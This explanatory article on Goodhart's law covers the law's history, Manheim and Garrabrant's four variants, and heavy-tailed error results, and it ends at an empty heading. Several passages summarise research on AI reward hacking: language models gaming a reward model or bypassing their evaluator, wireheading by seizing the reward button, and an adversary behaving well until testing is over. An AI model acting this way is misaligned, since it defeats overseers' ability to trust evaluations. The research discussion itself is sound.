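# Goodhart's law and optimisation without limits in institutions and AI systems

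## What do Goodhart's law and optimisation without a limit mean?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistic tends to become less reliable once people use it to guide decisions. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England in the 1970s. Most people know it in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Teachers cite it when discussing exam results, and AI researchers cite it when discussing the scores they train their systems on.

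Optimisation without a limit is a different idea from Goodhart's law, though the two often occur together. An optimising process is anything, such as a sales team or a piece of software, that keeps choosing whatever raises some quantity. It has no limit of its own if no amount of that quantity would count as enough.

### Where the law comes from

The law grew out of an estimate that went wrong. Around 1970 the Bank of England asked Goodhart to find out whether the demand for money in Britain, meaning how much money people would hold, could be predicted from incomes and interest rates. In *Whither Now?*, a memoir of his career, Goodhart (1997) recalled that the relationship came out quite stable. The main British banks had faced direct limits on their lending more or less continuously since 1939. If the demand for money responded predictably to interest rates, the Bank could drop those limits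 and rely on interest rates alone. It used his result as one of its arguments for doing so, and the Treasury gave way in 1971.

Bank lending then rose sharply in 1972 and 1973. So did broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, and it grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain. The relationship had broken down after a couple of years. Critics blamed lax monetary policy, but Goodhart attributed much of the growth to the reform itself. Banks that were now free to compete offered much better rates on large deposits, and some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had just borrowed. Narrow money, which excludes those deposits, continued to follow its earlier pattern. Goodhart also noticed that estimates of this kind became unreliable in most developed countries in those years, but the worst breakdown was almost always in the definition of money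 that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

Goodhart described this pattern jokingly in a footnote written for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. He wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". In his encyclopedia entry on the subject, reposted online as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), he calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on some limited observation and no deeper analysis. He grants that the oil shock and the property boom and bust would have disturbed these relationships anyway, but he was struck that the ones chosen for control fared worst.

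Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, had reached a similar view from evaluating public programmes. Campbell's law, as given in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), is that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The paper adds that Campbell's law arguably came first. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) states without qualification that it did, although the works it cites date from 1979 for Campbell and 1975 for Goodhart. The case for Campbell therefore has to rest on his earlier writing. In *Reforms as Experiments* (1969), he warned that if researchers used their data to judge individual administrators, the measurement system would "surely be sabotaged". Campbell thus expressed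 the idea six years before Goodhart's Sydney paper, though he had not yet stated it as a law.

The popular wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not from Goodhart. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, had written that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure" and called this Goodhart's law. Strathern reworded it a year later in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities. She was writing about examinations, and her next sentence, reprinted in Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)*, observed that the more people come to expect good examination results, the less useful the results are for distinguishing between candidates.

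### How the popular wording differs from Goodhart's own

Goodhart was describing a correlation observed under one set of rules and then relied on under another. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives an example. Sales of wedding rings rise some months before weddings, and births follow a year or so later, so ring sales predict births. The correlation is real, but if a government restricted ring sales to reduce births, people would marry without rings or have children without marrying, and ring sales would no longer predict births.

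The regularity in this story depended on habits that the policy disturbed. Nobody was gaming a number, and most of the couples would not know that one exists. Disturbed habits are also the core of the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that relationships estimated under one policy cannot predict the results of another. Steele finds Goodhart more pessimistic than Lucas, who thought forecasters could avoid the problem by building people's likely reactions into the model.

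Strathern's wording leaves out the correlation and the change of rules, and covers any measure that becomes a target. It does not describe the British episode very well. The relationship that the Bank had relied on broke down in 1972 and 1973, but the government published no monetary targets until 1976, the year after the footnote.

Some readers want to return to the narrow meaning of Goodhart's law. The blog post *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* argues that a direct count of what an organisation produces is not a "statistical regularity". On this view, the count isn't a proxy for anything, so nobody can game it, and "teaching to the test" just means testing the wrong thing. The post is right that the law doesn't apply when the number is itself the goal, but it goes too far in saying that nobody can game a direct count, since a clerk can falsify one as easily as an indirect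 count. Organisations also rarely measure exactly what they want. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) lists the usual proxies: clicks for what readers like, arrests for crime, and pupils' test scores for good teaching.

Goodhart's sentence describes a correlation that fails, and Strathern's describes a measure that stops working as one. Neither implies that the thing people cared about has got worse. Only the second half of Campbell's law is about damage to the process itself, and that claim needs its own evidence.

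### The terms, in a call centre

A firm might run a call centre to solve its customers' problems. Solving those problems is the *goal*, written G. Nobody at head office can listen to every call, so the firm judges its agents on calls per hour, which is the *proxy*, or metric, written M.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe a system that can be in many possible states s, which in the call centre are the different ways of handling a shift. Each state has a value G(s), which the manager does not know well enough to act on, and a proxy value M(s), which the manager can see. The manager chooses a threshold c and permits only states in which M(s) ≥ c. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly the manager selects for a high proxy value, and it rises with c. Keeping only the top 1% of agents applies much more pressure than keeping every agent who beats the average.

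The *discrepancy* is the difference M − G. If G is the number of problems solved per hour, the discrepancy is the number of calls that solved nothing. Some invented figures show how it can behave:

| Calls per hour (M) | Minutes per call | Problems solved (G) | Discrepancy (M − G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 15 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 20 | 3 | 7 | 13 |

Between ten calls and fifteen, the manager is right to trust the count, because a higher count goes with more solved problems. Somewhere after that, *over-optimisation* begins, and the count keeps rising while the goal stops improving. The manager can't detect this from the count alone. The call centre may even look better, because customers who got no help ring again and add to the count. Manheim and Garrabrant sort Goodhart effects into four variants, based broadly on whether the gap can arise from noise, new conditions, a mistake about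 causes or someone's scheming.

A *stopping criterion* is a rule inside the optimiser that determines when it has done enough. An example is "Take twelve calls an hour, and after that stay on the line as long as the customer needs." An *external limit* is anything outside the optimiser that stops it, such as an empty queue.

In machine learning, the proxy is a target from the start. Training a neural network means adjusting its internal parameters until a cost function, a formula for how badly the network is doing, gives a much lower value. Thomas and Uminsky point out that the measure in this process is the target by definition. In the call centre, by contrast, somebody watched the count for a time before anyone received a bonus for it.

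### What usually brings a process to a halt

Almost everything in ordinary life stops growing at some point, because of either an internal or an external limit. The limit is external if an optimiser that has stopped would start again when given more of whatever it had run short of, and internal if it would not.

| Kind of limit | In the call centre | Where it lies |
|---|---|---|
| Satiation | The agent has taken twelve calls and has no use for a thirteenth | Inside |
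| Diminishing returns | Each further cut to the greeting saves less time than the last | Outside, unless the optimiser weighs the gain against something else |
| Cost | The firm cannot pay for another agent | Outside, unless the objective itself counts the cost |
| Scarcity | The queue is empty | Outside |
| Opposition | Staff strike, customers leave, a regulator steps in | Outside |
| Ignorance | Nobody can think of a way to end calls any sooner | Outside |

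Diminishing returns slow an optimiser down but do not by themselves stop it. An optimiser that values only a higher count will keep pursuing smaller and smaller gains. It stops only if it also values something else it could do with the effort. Cost works in a similar way. A firm that wants profit stops hiring when another worker would add more to wages than to revenue, but a department that wants only a higher count spends until the money runs out and resumes when next year's budget arrives.

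Ignorance counts as an outside limit, even though it is in the optimiser's head. A manager who does not know how to shorten calls has not decided that they are short enough, and will start shortening them again once a consultant suggests a way. Ignorance is also the least dependable limit on the list, because a more capable optimiser has less of it.

Satiation does occur in real organisations, sometimes for bad reasons. Thomas and Uminsky repeat a saying about factories under Soviet planning, that a wise director fulfils the plan by 105% but never by 125%. The director could have produced more but chose not to, because planners would have raised the next year's target to match.

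Washington State University's *Campbell's law and performance evaluations* (2015) argues that metrics escape the limits that constrain physical things. Its example is the journal impact factor, which measures how often other researchers cite a journal's articles. It claims that such numbers "can grow without bound" because they lack the restoring feedback that keeps a real system in check, whereas in a physical system something always breaks first. Its appeal to entropy is loose, and an impact factor cannot rise for ever, since researchers write only so many papers with only so many references. But the point about feedback is a good one. Somebody notices when an overworked machine gets hot, but an inflated number looks the same as an accurate one, and the people who would have to object are often the people it makes look good.

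### Two separate claims

These ideas lead to two claims that should be treated separately. The *distortion claim* is that pursuing a proxy without limit undermines the goal it stood for. The *encroachment claim* is that an optimising process with no stopping criterion takes money, staff, land or control away from other purposes.

Distortion and encroachment are easy to confuse. In the abstract of *‘Improving ratings’*, Strathern describes audit as having "a life of its own that jeopardizes the life it audits" and refers to the "runaway character" of assessment. Audit would cause distortion if it harmed the teaching it was meant to check, and encroachment if it grew until it took up the working week. A university could have either problem without the other.

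Distortion can occur without encroachment. In the call centre example, an agent might hang up on every customer after thirty seconds. The call count would rise sharply and nobody would get any help, but the call centre would have the same desks and staff as before and would have taken nothing from the rest of the firm. Distortion can also occur when the target has a limit. A quota of exactly twenty calls an hour has a clear stopping point, yet on the invented figures it still leaves customers worse off than a quota of ten.

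A landowner who wants to sell as much groundwater as possible can cause encroachment without distortion. A meter on the pipe counts every litre sold, so the proxy, the meter reading, matches his goal exactly however hard he pumps. He adds pumps for as long as buyers will pay, and the neighbours' wells run dry. The extreme version is a thought experiment about a machine that turns everything within reach into paperclips.

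Whether the second case also counts as distortion depends on whose goal is meant. If the goal includes everything that anybody affected cares about, it does count. The village wanted working wells, and the damage came from using litres sold as a poor proxy for that. Encroachment is then one more way for a proxy to go wrong. If the goal is only what the person running the process wants, the two cases remain distinct, because the landowner has succeeded completely. The distinction also matters in practice because the two problems need different repairs. A more accurate meter would do nothing for the neighbours, but a cap on pumping would help them even if the meter were wrong.

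## In what ways does a metric come apart from its goal?

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of Goodhart's law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They look alike to an observer because the metric improves more than the goal in each, but they need different remedies. For example, stopping optimisation early is good advice for extremal failure but bad advice for regressional failure.

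### Regressional: selecting the luck along with the ability

Suppose a firm hires the applicant who scores highest on a test. The score depends on both ability and luck, so the top scorer probably has high ability but was probably also lucky, and the luck will not last. If the metric M is the goal G plus noise, selecting for high M also selects for high noise. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone. Taller players are better on average, but the team will disappoint anyone who expected that trend to hold as strongly for the players picked.

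The size of the disappointment is easy to work out when the goal and the noise are independent and both follow a normal distribution. Suppose that scores and goal both average zero, that scores have a variance of 1, and that the correlation between score and goal is 0.9. The square of the correlation, 0.81, is the share of the variance in scores that comes from the goal, and the other 0.19 is noise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a general formula that in this case reduces to:

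E(G | M = m) = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise)) = 0.81m

The left-hand side means the average value of the goal among applicants who score m.

| Score (M) | Average goal (G) | Average noise (M − G) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.62 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 2.43 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 3.24 | 0.76 |

An applicant who scores 3 delivers 2.43 on average, and only about one in fourteen delivers 3 or more. The shortfall grows with the score, but the average delivered keeps rising too, so an applicant who scores 4 can still be expected to deliver more than one who scores 3. A firm that stopped early, by refusing to hire anyone who scored above 3, would only lose good people.

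A better metric narrows the gap. If the correlation rises to 0.95, an applicant who scores 3 delivers 2.71 on average. No imperfect metric eliminates the gap, which is why Manheim and Garrabrant call this variant the most fundamental and say that nobody can avoid it. The firm can still avoid being surprised if it multiplies the score by 0.81 before promising anyone results. Demski and Garrabrant recommend this kind of correction, called a Bayes estimate, which moves a noisy measurement towards typical values.

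Correcting a measurement with a Bayes estimate usually changes the forecast but not the choice, though there is an exception. Suppose the goal has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the instrument adds or subtracts exactly 10 with even odds. A reading of 10.5 then almost certainly means a true value of 0.5, and a reading of −7.5 almost certainly means 2.5, so the option with the lower reading is better. However, Bayes estimates are often too hard to compute, and they are only as good as their assumptions about what is likely.

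It is debatable whether any of this counts as Goodhart's law. The multiplier is 0.81 at every score, so the test is as good a guide to ability at the top as in the middle. But the correlation between score and ability does weaken within the selected group. Among the top 1% of scorers in this example, it falls from 0.9 to about 0.54, because their scores are so close together that luck accounts for much more of the difference between them. Strathern observed something similar about examinations. Whether the goal can decline under further optimisation also depends on how the noise is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that further optimisation can harm the goal when the discrepancy is heavy-tailed.

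### Extremal: leaving the range that anyone has observed

People learn how a proxy relates to a goal from ordinary cases, but selecting strongly on the proxy favours unusual cases. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways the relationship can fail in those cases.

A metric can diverge from its goal because people have learned a simplified version of the relationship between them, even though the true relationship is the same everywhere. For example, the true relationship might be G = M − 0.01M³, where M is the score on the metric and G is how well the goal is met. For scores between 0 and 2, G is at most 0.08 below M, a gap that a little noise would hide, so any sensible person looking at the data would conclude that G = M. But G peaks at a score of about 5.8 and falls back to zero at 10.

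In the other, the relationship itself changes at some boundary a:

G = M + x when M ≤ a, and G = M + y when M > a

If y is much lower than x, the goal drops sharply at the boundary. The paper's example is wind speed, which rises with height according to one rule near the ground and another above the atmospheric boundary layer. Someone who had learned the first rule perfectly could still predict the wrong wind speed above that layer.

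Extremal failure can stay hidden until the optimisation pressure is strong. Weak selection produces only cases from the familiar range, where the proxy works. Checking the correlation more carefully doesn't help, because the data come from that same range. Demski and Garrabrant compare the difference between regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. They find extremal failure especially worrying because a system's behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning.

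Gao and colleagues saw a similar decline in language models. They optimised the models against a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers a judge would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained other reward models to imitate it. When they optimised hard against one of these imitations, the gold score rose for a while and then fell. Well-behaved noise cannot produce a fall, and they attributed it mainly to extremal failure. They gave the example of answer length: if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns to reward length and keeps doing so after extra length has stopped helping. In other experiments, they had seen optimised models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

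Stopping early works against this variant if somebody knows where to stop. Demski and Garrabrant discuss the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the best fraction of ordinary options, as a way to optimise somewhat without straying too far from those options. A better metric also helps. In the experiments, the decline weakened smoothly as the reward model grew. But Demski and Garrabrant doubt that improving the judge can remove the problem. Any judge, including a human, becomes unreliable when it evaluates proposals selected by a long search for whatever that judge finds attractive.

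### Causal: raising the number without touching what produces it

Experienced agents in a call centre take more calls and solve more problems, so the two are correlated. A manager who hires the fastest agents also gets experienced ones. If the manager instead orders novices to speed up, they take more calls without becoming more experienced. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation distinguishes the two cases. E(G | M = m) is the average number of problems solved by agents who happen to take m calls, and E(G | do(M = m)) is the average when somebody makes them take m calls. In the causal variant, only the first rises with m.

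Manheim and Garrabrant sort these cases by where someone intervenes. The intervention may change a shared cause of the goal and the metric, as when the manager trains the novices. That can be worthwhile, but once all the agents have similar experience, the count is a poorer guide to which of them solve problems. The intervention may instead change an intermediate step between goal and metric, as when a firm counts closed cases and its software starts closing them automatically. Or someone may alter the figures directly.

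Thomas and Uminsky give a medical example of a shared cause. Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked for the items in patients' records that best predicted a future stroke, and found that they included accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies. The model had mostly identified people who use health care a lot, who therefore have more of everything in their records, including diagnosed strokes. These items may accurately predict recorded strokes, but cancelling colonoscopies would not prevent any strokes. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) traces reward hacking in AI reasoning systems to a shared cause too. Some features of meaning influence both the reasoning a model generates and the score that reasoning receives, so worthless reasoning can score well.

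Putting more pressure on the wrong variable mostly wastes effort. The goal may be unaffected, or it may suffer, as when novices rush their customers. Stopping early therefore limits the waste and harm but doesn't advance the goal. Measuring more precisely doesn't help either, because a perfectly accurate count of calls has the same problem. A different metric helps if people can raise it only by doing something that also raises the goal.

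### Adversarial: somebody who responds to the metric

The adversarial variant needs a second agent, with its own aims, who knows or guesses which metric will decide the outcome and acts accordingly. Announcing a bonus, for example, changes how people behave but doesn't affect luck. Without such an agent, the remaining errors don't tend to favour anyone's interests.

Manheim and Garrabrant's model shows how such an agent can profit without falsifying a single reading. Suppose a buyer chooses products by a metric equal to the buyer's goal plus an error X, where X is the amount by which a quotation flatters the product. The supplier's goal is profit, and the supplier decides what to offer by a metric of its own:

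M(buyer) = G(buyer) + X

M(supplier) = G(supplier) × X

The supplier's metric multiplies an item's profit by X, which measures how flattering its quotation is. This product is high when both factors are positive or both are strongly negative. The buyer wants a high score and so rejects most items with a negative X, leaving those that are flattering and profitable for the supplier. If X averages zero and is independent of profit, the metric is uncorrelated with profit across all items, and it becomes a useful guide to profit only because the buyer selects as predicted.

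When the party in charge pays people according to a metric, those people pursue the metric in addition to whatever they wanted before. Manheim and Garrabrant call the results cobra effects, after a story they treat as doubtful. In the story, British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money, which the authorities had not anticipated. Online platforms that rank products by their reviews face the same problem today, and Thomas and Uminsky report marketplaces for fake reviews and fake followers.

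People have more reason to manipulate a metric when more depends on it. Stopping optimisation early is less reliable here than in the extremal case because, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, an adversary has reason to behave well until testing is over. A better metric works until people learn to game it. Thomas and Uminsky suggest using several metrics at once, and cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which replaced billable hours with seven criteria for awarding bonuses. Seven criteria are harder to game than one, but someone has to judge some of them, such as integrity.

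The second agent can also come from inside the system. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a search through a large enough space of possible programs or plans is bound to include some that act as adversaries. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought the models they used were too weak for this, and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how AI systems earn scores in unintended ways, has separate headings for systems that game their evaluator and systems that bypass it through their environment.

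### How real cases mix them

Manheim and Garrabrant say that the variants often occur together. The adversarial variant is defined by who breaks the relationship between metric and goal, while the other three are defined by how it breaks, and an adversary can break it in any of those ways. If a teacher alters pupils' grades, the error is causal when the teacher relies on the grades and adversarial when the school uses them to judge the teacher. The adversarial case can also harm other people. Thomas and Uminsky note that when inflated scores fall back to average the following year, the honest teacher who inherits the class can lose their job.

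The same behaviour can also fit two variants of Goodhart's law. Gao and colleagues use long answers to illustrate extremal failure, assuming that length is correlated with quality up to a point. They also use them to illustrate causal failure, assuming that informative answers are both longer and better, so that length alone never improves an answer. An experiment could distinguish the two by padding short answers without adding information. If the padding doesn't improve them even at ordinary lengths, the failure is causal.

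The curves in "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" can't fully separate the kinds of failure. When optimisation consists of drawing many answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score, which stands in for the true goal, follows d(α − βd). Here d measures how far optimisation has moved the model from its starting point, and α and β are fitted constants. The paper interprets β, which produces the decline, as mostly extremal failure, and the gap between α and the slope of the proxy score as regressional failure. But it expects causal failure to look much like regressional failure in this data, so the curves can distinguish a fall in the gold score from a gain smaller than the proxy predicts, but can't show whether that shortfall comes from chance error or a mistaken cause.

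Essay-marking software, which Thomas and Uminsky say at least 22 American states use, probably has all four faults. It marks mainly on features such as sentence length, vocabulary and spelling. Any such mark contains some noise. The causal fault is that longer words do not make a pupil's argument better. The software also gives high marks to computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words, which is an extremal fault because no ordinary pupil writes like that. It gave essays by students from mainland China higher marks than expert human graders did, possibly because the students had memorised passages to suit it.

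Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the variants tend to appear in a rough order as optimisation grows stronger, with regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. This order is plausible for a machine searching through options, because the search has to find an adversary before the adversary can act. It is less convincing for institutions, which are full of capable agents from the start. Even a modest pass mark can lead people to cheat if they will lose their jobs for missing it.

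### Whether there are only four

Neither paper presents the list as complete. Both refer to "(at least) four" mechanisms, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes the taxonomy as a useful separation of cases that does not fully formalise the problem. Demski and Garrabrant raise a possible fifth, *wireheading*, in which an agent seizes control of the signal that rewards it, for instance by taking over the button that its programmers press when they are pleased. They think wireheading could count as extremal, since the very highest scores tend to come from tampering, as causal, since tampering breaks the link between the button and good behaviour, or as a separate mechanism.

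In *Goodhart typology via structure function and randomness*, written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz claims to give a complete list of the ways a metric can diverge from its goal. A causal diagram consists of a structure (which variables affect which), functions (by how much) and random components, so anyone who misunderstands a situation must be wrong about at least one of these. Mateusz classifies causal failures as errors about structure and extremal failures as errors about functions, and treats adversaries as one more way that conditions can change between learning and acting.

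To be complete, Mateusz's account has to exclude the plainest regressional case. He counts a Goodhart failure only when the person would, in hindsight, have acted differently, and the firm that hired the applicant with a score of 3 would have made the same choice. Manheim and Garrabrant also dispute the premise that every failure starts from a misunderstanding. They argue that building many windmills in one place slows the wind there, which can undo the earlier relationship even if the builder understood it correctly. Mateusz is more convincing on this point, since a builder who foresaw the slowing would have allowed for it.

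Treating an adversary as a change of conditions is harder to defend. A forecaster's correction for a change in the weather holds until the weather changes again for unrelated reasons, whereas an adversary changes because of the correction. Unlike Mateusz, *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) classifies failures among several agents separately, on the grounds that they are more complex and may be harder to prevent.

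Goodhart's own case does not fit neatly into the four categories. It is causal because the Bank of England's reform disrupted the estimate. The banks acted in their own interest, like adversaries, but they had no reason to care about an economist's equation.

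## When does further optimisation do harm instead of merely no good?

Optimising a metric too far can make the goal level off or start to fall, even as the score keeps climbing. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the first outcome weak Goodhart and the second strong Goodhart. They prove that the outcome depends mainly on how often the metric is wrong by a very large amount, and that a high correlation between metric and goal is not enough to determine it.

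In their model, somebody chooses from a large pool of options, such as research papers, strategic plans or neural network settings. Each option's score M is the goal G plus the discrepancy, and the chooser keeps only the highest-scoring fraction α. In all but one of their theorems the discrepancy is independent of the goal, so good options are just as prone to error as bad ones.

Some discrepancies do no harm. In the simplest case, from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a metric overstates every option by the same amount. The ranking is still right, so selecting on M gives the same result as selecting on G.

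### Three metrics with the same correlation

Suppose the goal takes every value between 0 and 1 equally often, so that an option picked at random averages 0.5. Suppose also that three metrics each have a correlation of 0.94 with the goal. Their errors have the same standard deviation, 0.1, and differ only in shape:

- Normal errors become rarer at an ever faster rate as they get larger.
- Exponential errors become rarer at a steady rate. Each extra 0.1 makes an error about 2.7 times rarer.
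- Power-law errors have a heavy tail. Doubling the size of an error makes it only about 5.7 times rarer, however large it already is.

The model then gives these averages for the goal among the options kept:

| Options kept | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Top 10% | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Top 1% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
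| Top 0.01% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.58 |

With normal errors, the goal keeps rising slowly towards 1. With exponential errors, it levels off at 0.90, which is weak Goodhart. With power-law errors, it peaks at about 0.925 when the chooser keeps the top 7 or 8%, then falls back towards 0.5, which is strong Goodhart.

The power-law metric is the best of the three at the top 10%. Its errors have the same standard deviation as those of the other two, but a few enormous errors account for much of that spread, so most options have scores that are nearly right. Anyone who compared the three metrics under moderate optimisation pressure would therefore pick the one that fails worst under heavy pressure.

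### Why the top scorers end up being mostly error

An option can reach a very high score by being good and having a large error, or by being bad and having a slightly larger error. Which is more likely depends on how much rarer the slightly larger error is.

To clear a bar of 10, the best possible option (G = 1) needs an error of at least 9, and the worst (G = 0) needs an error of at least 10. With the power-law errors above, the best option is 5.7 times as likely as the worst to clear a bar of 2, but only 1.3 times as likely to clear a bar of 10 and 1.03 times as likely to clear a bar of 100. When the bar is that high, an option's quality hardly affects whether it clears the bar, so the options that do are close to a random sample of the pool.

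With the exponential errors, the best option is about 22,000 times more likely than the worst to exceed any threshold above 1. Raising the threshold doesn't change that advantage, so the goal's value levels off. With normal errors, the advantage grows without limit as the threshold rises.

Heavy-tailed errors can also make the correlation between score and true value negative among the options that pass the threshold. El-Mhamdi and Hoang explain that a bad option needs a large error to pass, and a power-law error that has to be large tends to exceed the required size by an amount proportional to it. With the threshold at 2, the worst options that pass score 3.3 on average and the best only 2.7. Raising the threshold slightly therefore removes good options faster than bad ones.

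If the goal also follows a power law and its tail is heavier than the error's, the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers approaches 1, because the extreme scores mostly belong to options that are also extreme on the goal. If the error's tail is much heavier, optimisation still does harm eventually, but the harm can come very late. In one example, where the error's standard deviation is 1/256 of the goal's, strong Goodhart appears only when the chooser keeps about one option in four million.

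Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a more general version for best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. They assume that the goal has a best and a worst possible value and that the error is independent of the goal. The result depends on how steeply the logarithm of the error's probability density falls for very large errors. If the slope keeps getting steeper, the goal approaches its maximum as N grows. If the slope settles at a nonzero constant, the goal approaches a plateau above the average, and if it flattens to zero, the goal returns to the average.

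El-Mhamdi and Hoang could not analyse log-normal errors (errors whose logarithm is normal), but their numerical calculations suggested that the goal rises, falls and then rises again to a new high. They warned that the calculations might be unreliable. Gui and colleagues list log-normal errors among those that send the goal back to the average, so any second rise can't last.

### How narrowly is it safe to select?

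El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors is that keeping a smaller fraction of the pool than ε can be counterproductive, where ε is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the goal. If the error and the goal are independent, ε = √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between metric and goal across the whole pool.

The rule allows very little selection. At a correlation of 0.9, which most people would consider excellent, the chooser should keep at least about the top 49%. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%. To select the top 1% safely, the chooser would need a correlation of 0.99995.

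Normal errors allow much stricter selection. The paper's rough condition for a healthy correlation among the options kept is α > exp(−1/(2ε²)). At a correlation of 0.99, the chooser could keep as few as one option in fifty billion and still meet it. A chooser who went further would lose the ability to rank the remaining options, but the average goal value would still rise.

The percentages for heavy tails are rough because they come from setting α equal to ε, while the theorems show only that the trouble begins when α is somewhere around that size. In the power-law column above, ε is 0.35, so the rule is to keep the top 35%, where the goal averages 0.82. The goal keeps improving until the top 7 or 8%, so following the rule is safe in that case but achieves about a tenth less than selecting on the metric could have.

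Applying the rule also requires knowing the correlation and whether the errors have a heavy tail, both of which are hard to find out. Nobody can compute the correlation without measuring the goal, and the correlation does not show whether the tail is heavy.

### Back to the average, or below it

"Harmful" can mean worse than moderate selection or worse than no selection at all, and popular accounts of Goodhart's law tend to miss the distinction. In the power-law column the goal ends at 0.5, which is what the chooser would have got by picking at random. Heavy selection has lost all the benefit of moderate selection, but it has not made things worse than no selection. The same is true whenever the goal is bounded and a heavy-tailed error is independent of it, because the error then decides which candidates win, and they are no better on the goal than a random draw.

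Selection can push the goal below its average only if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's sixth theorem gives an extreme example, in which the goal has no lower limit and the error's tail gets heavier as the goal gets worse. At every value of the goal, the errors average zero and have the same variance, so someone who checked the metric for bias and spread, separately for good and bad options, would find nothing wrong. Yet as selection gets harder, the average goal among the options kept falls without limit, because the highest scores come from the worst options, where the error's tail is heaviest.

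Further optimisation can do harm even without heavy tails if the error depends on the goal. Gui and colleagues prove that normally distributed errors can make best-of-N do worse than random choice if their spread is widest among options that score low on the goal. In one of their simulations where this happened, the metric still ranked pairs of options correctly 83% of the time.

An example with three possible answers, from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), shows how little it takes:

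| Answer | How often the model writes it | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Score and quality correlate at about 0.88 here because C is so rare. A single random answer has an average quality of 0.74. Drawing four answers and keeping the highest-scoring one raises the average to 0.84. With twenty draws it falls to 0.73, and with a hundred it falls to 0.47, since at least one answer will almost certainly be C. The metric overrates C and underrates the other two, so its error is largest where quality is lowest.

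*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* examines this kind of dependence more systematically. It begins with a goal and an error that are jointly normal, and assumes that the goal varies more than the error. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, which measures how far they rise together. When the chooser keeps only options that score above a high bar m, the average goal is about:

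m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the multiplier is 0.8 if the two are unrelated, 0.70 if c is 0.3, and 1.08 if c is −0.3. Dependence changes only how fast the goal rises. Meanwhile, the correlation between metric and goal among the options kept shrinks to zero. The paper calls this combination *benign* Goodhart, in which the metric can no longer rank those options but optimising it still raises the goal. The multiplier turns negative only if metric and goal were negatively correlated from the start, in which case nobody would have chosen the metric.

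The jointly normal case rules out errors that spread wider for bad options, so it doesn't conflict with Gui and colleagues' result. The 2025 paper's other example does link bad options to large errors, and there the goal falls to its minimum. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. Doubling the bar cuts the average goal to a quarter if the tail exponent is 3, and to a sixteenth if it is 5. This is one specially built example, so it shows that such a collapse is possible, but not how common it is.

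The two papers use "strong" differently. The 2025 paper calls a case strong only if the goal falls to its minimum, and weak if the goal returns to the average. The 2024 definition covers any case where further optimisation lowers the goal, so it includes both.

### A simulated recommender

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a case in which the error comes from a feedback loop. A recommender offers a user one item at each of 100 steps. Each item is a number, and the user's real taste is 0.2. After each item the user asks for a higher or a lower number, and the recommender adjusts by an amount that shrinks over time. But the user's requests drift towards the items already consumed. The designers know the user's real taste but underestimate the drift. Their metric gives the real taste as much weight as 50 past items, when it should have the weight of 5.

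The simulation covered 100,000 step sizes for the recommender. Across all of them, the metric and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The step size with the highest metric scored 61,099 on the metric but 986 on the goal, less than 2% of the goal's best attainable value of 56,539.

This is a large loss from one wrong parameter, but the formula for satisfaction makes extreme scores likely. An item within 0.01 of what the user currently wants adds about 9,000 to the total, compared with about 100 for an item within 0.1, so a few near-perfect matches can dominate the total. The loss is also measured against the best setting rather than a random one, so it doesn't show whether the goal fell below the average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that the example is not compelling evidence that Goodhart's law applies in practice. They offer it as a reason not to rule out the risk, especially where an algorithm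 changes the people it learns from.

### Can anyone find the breaking point beforehand?

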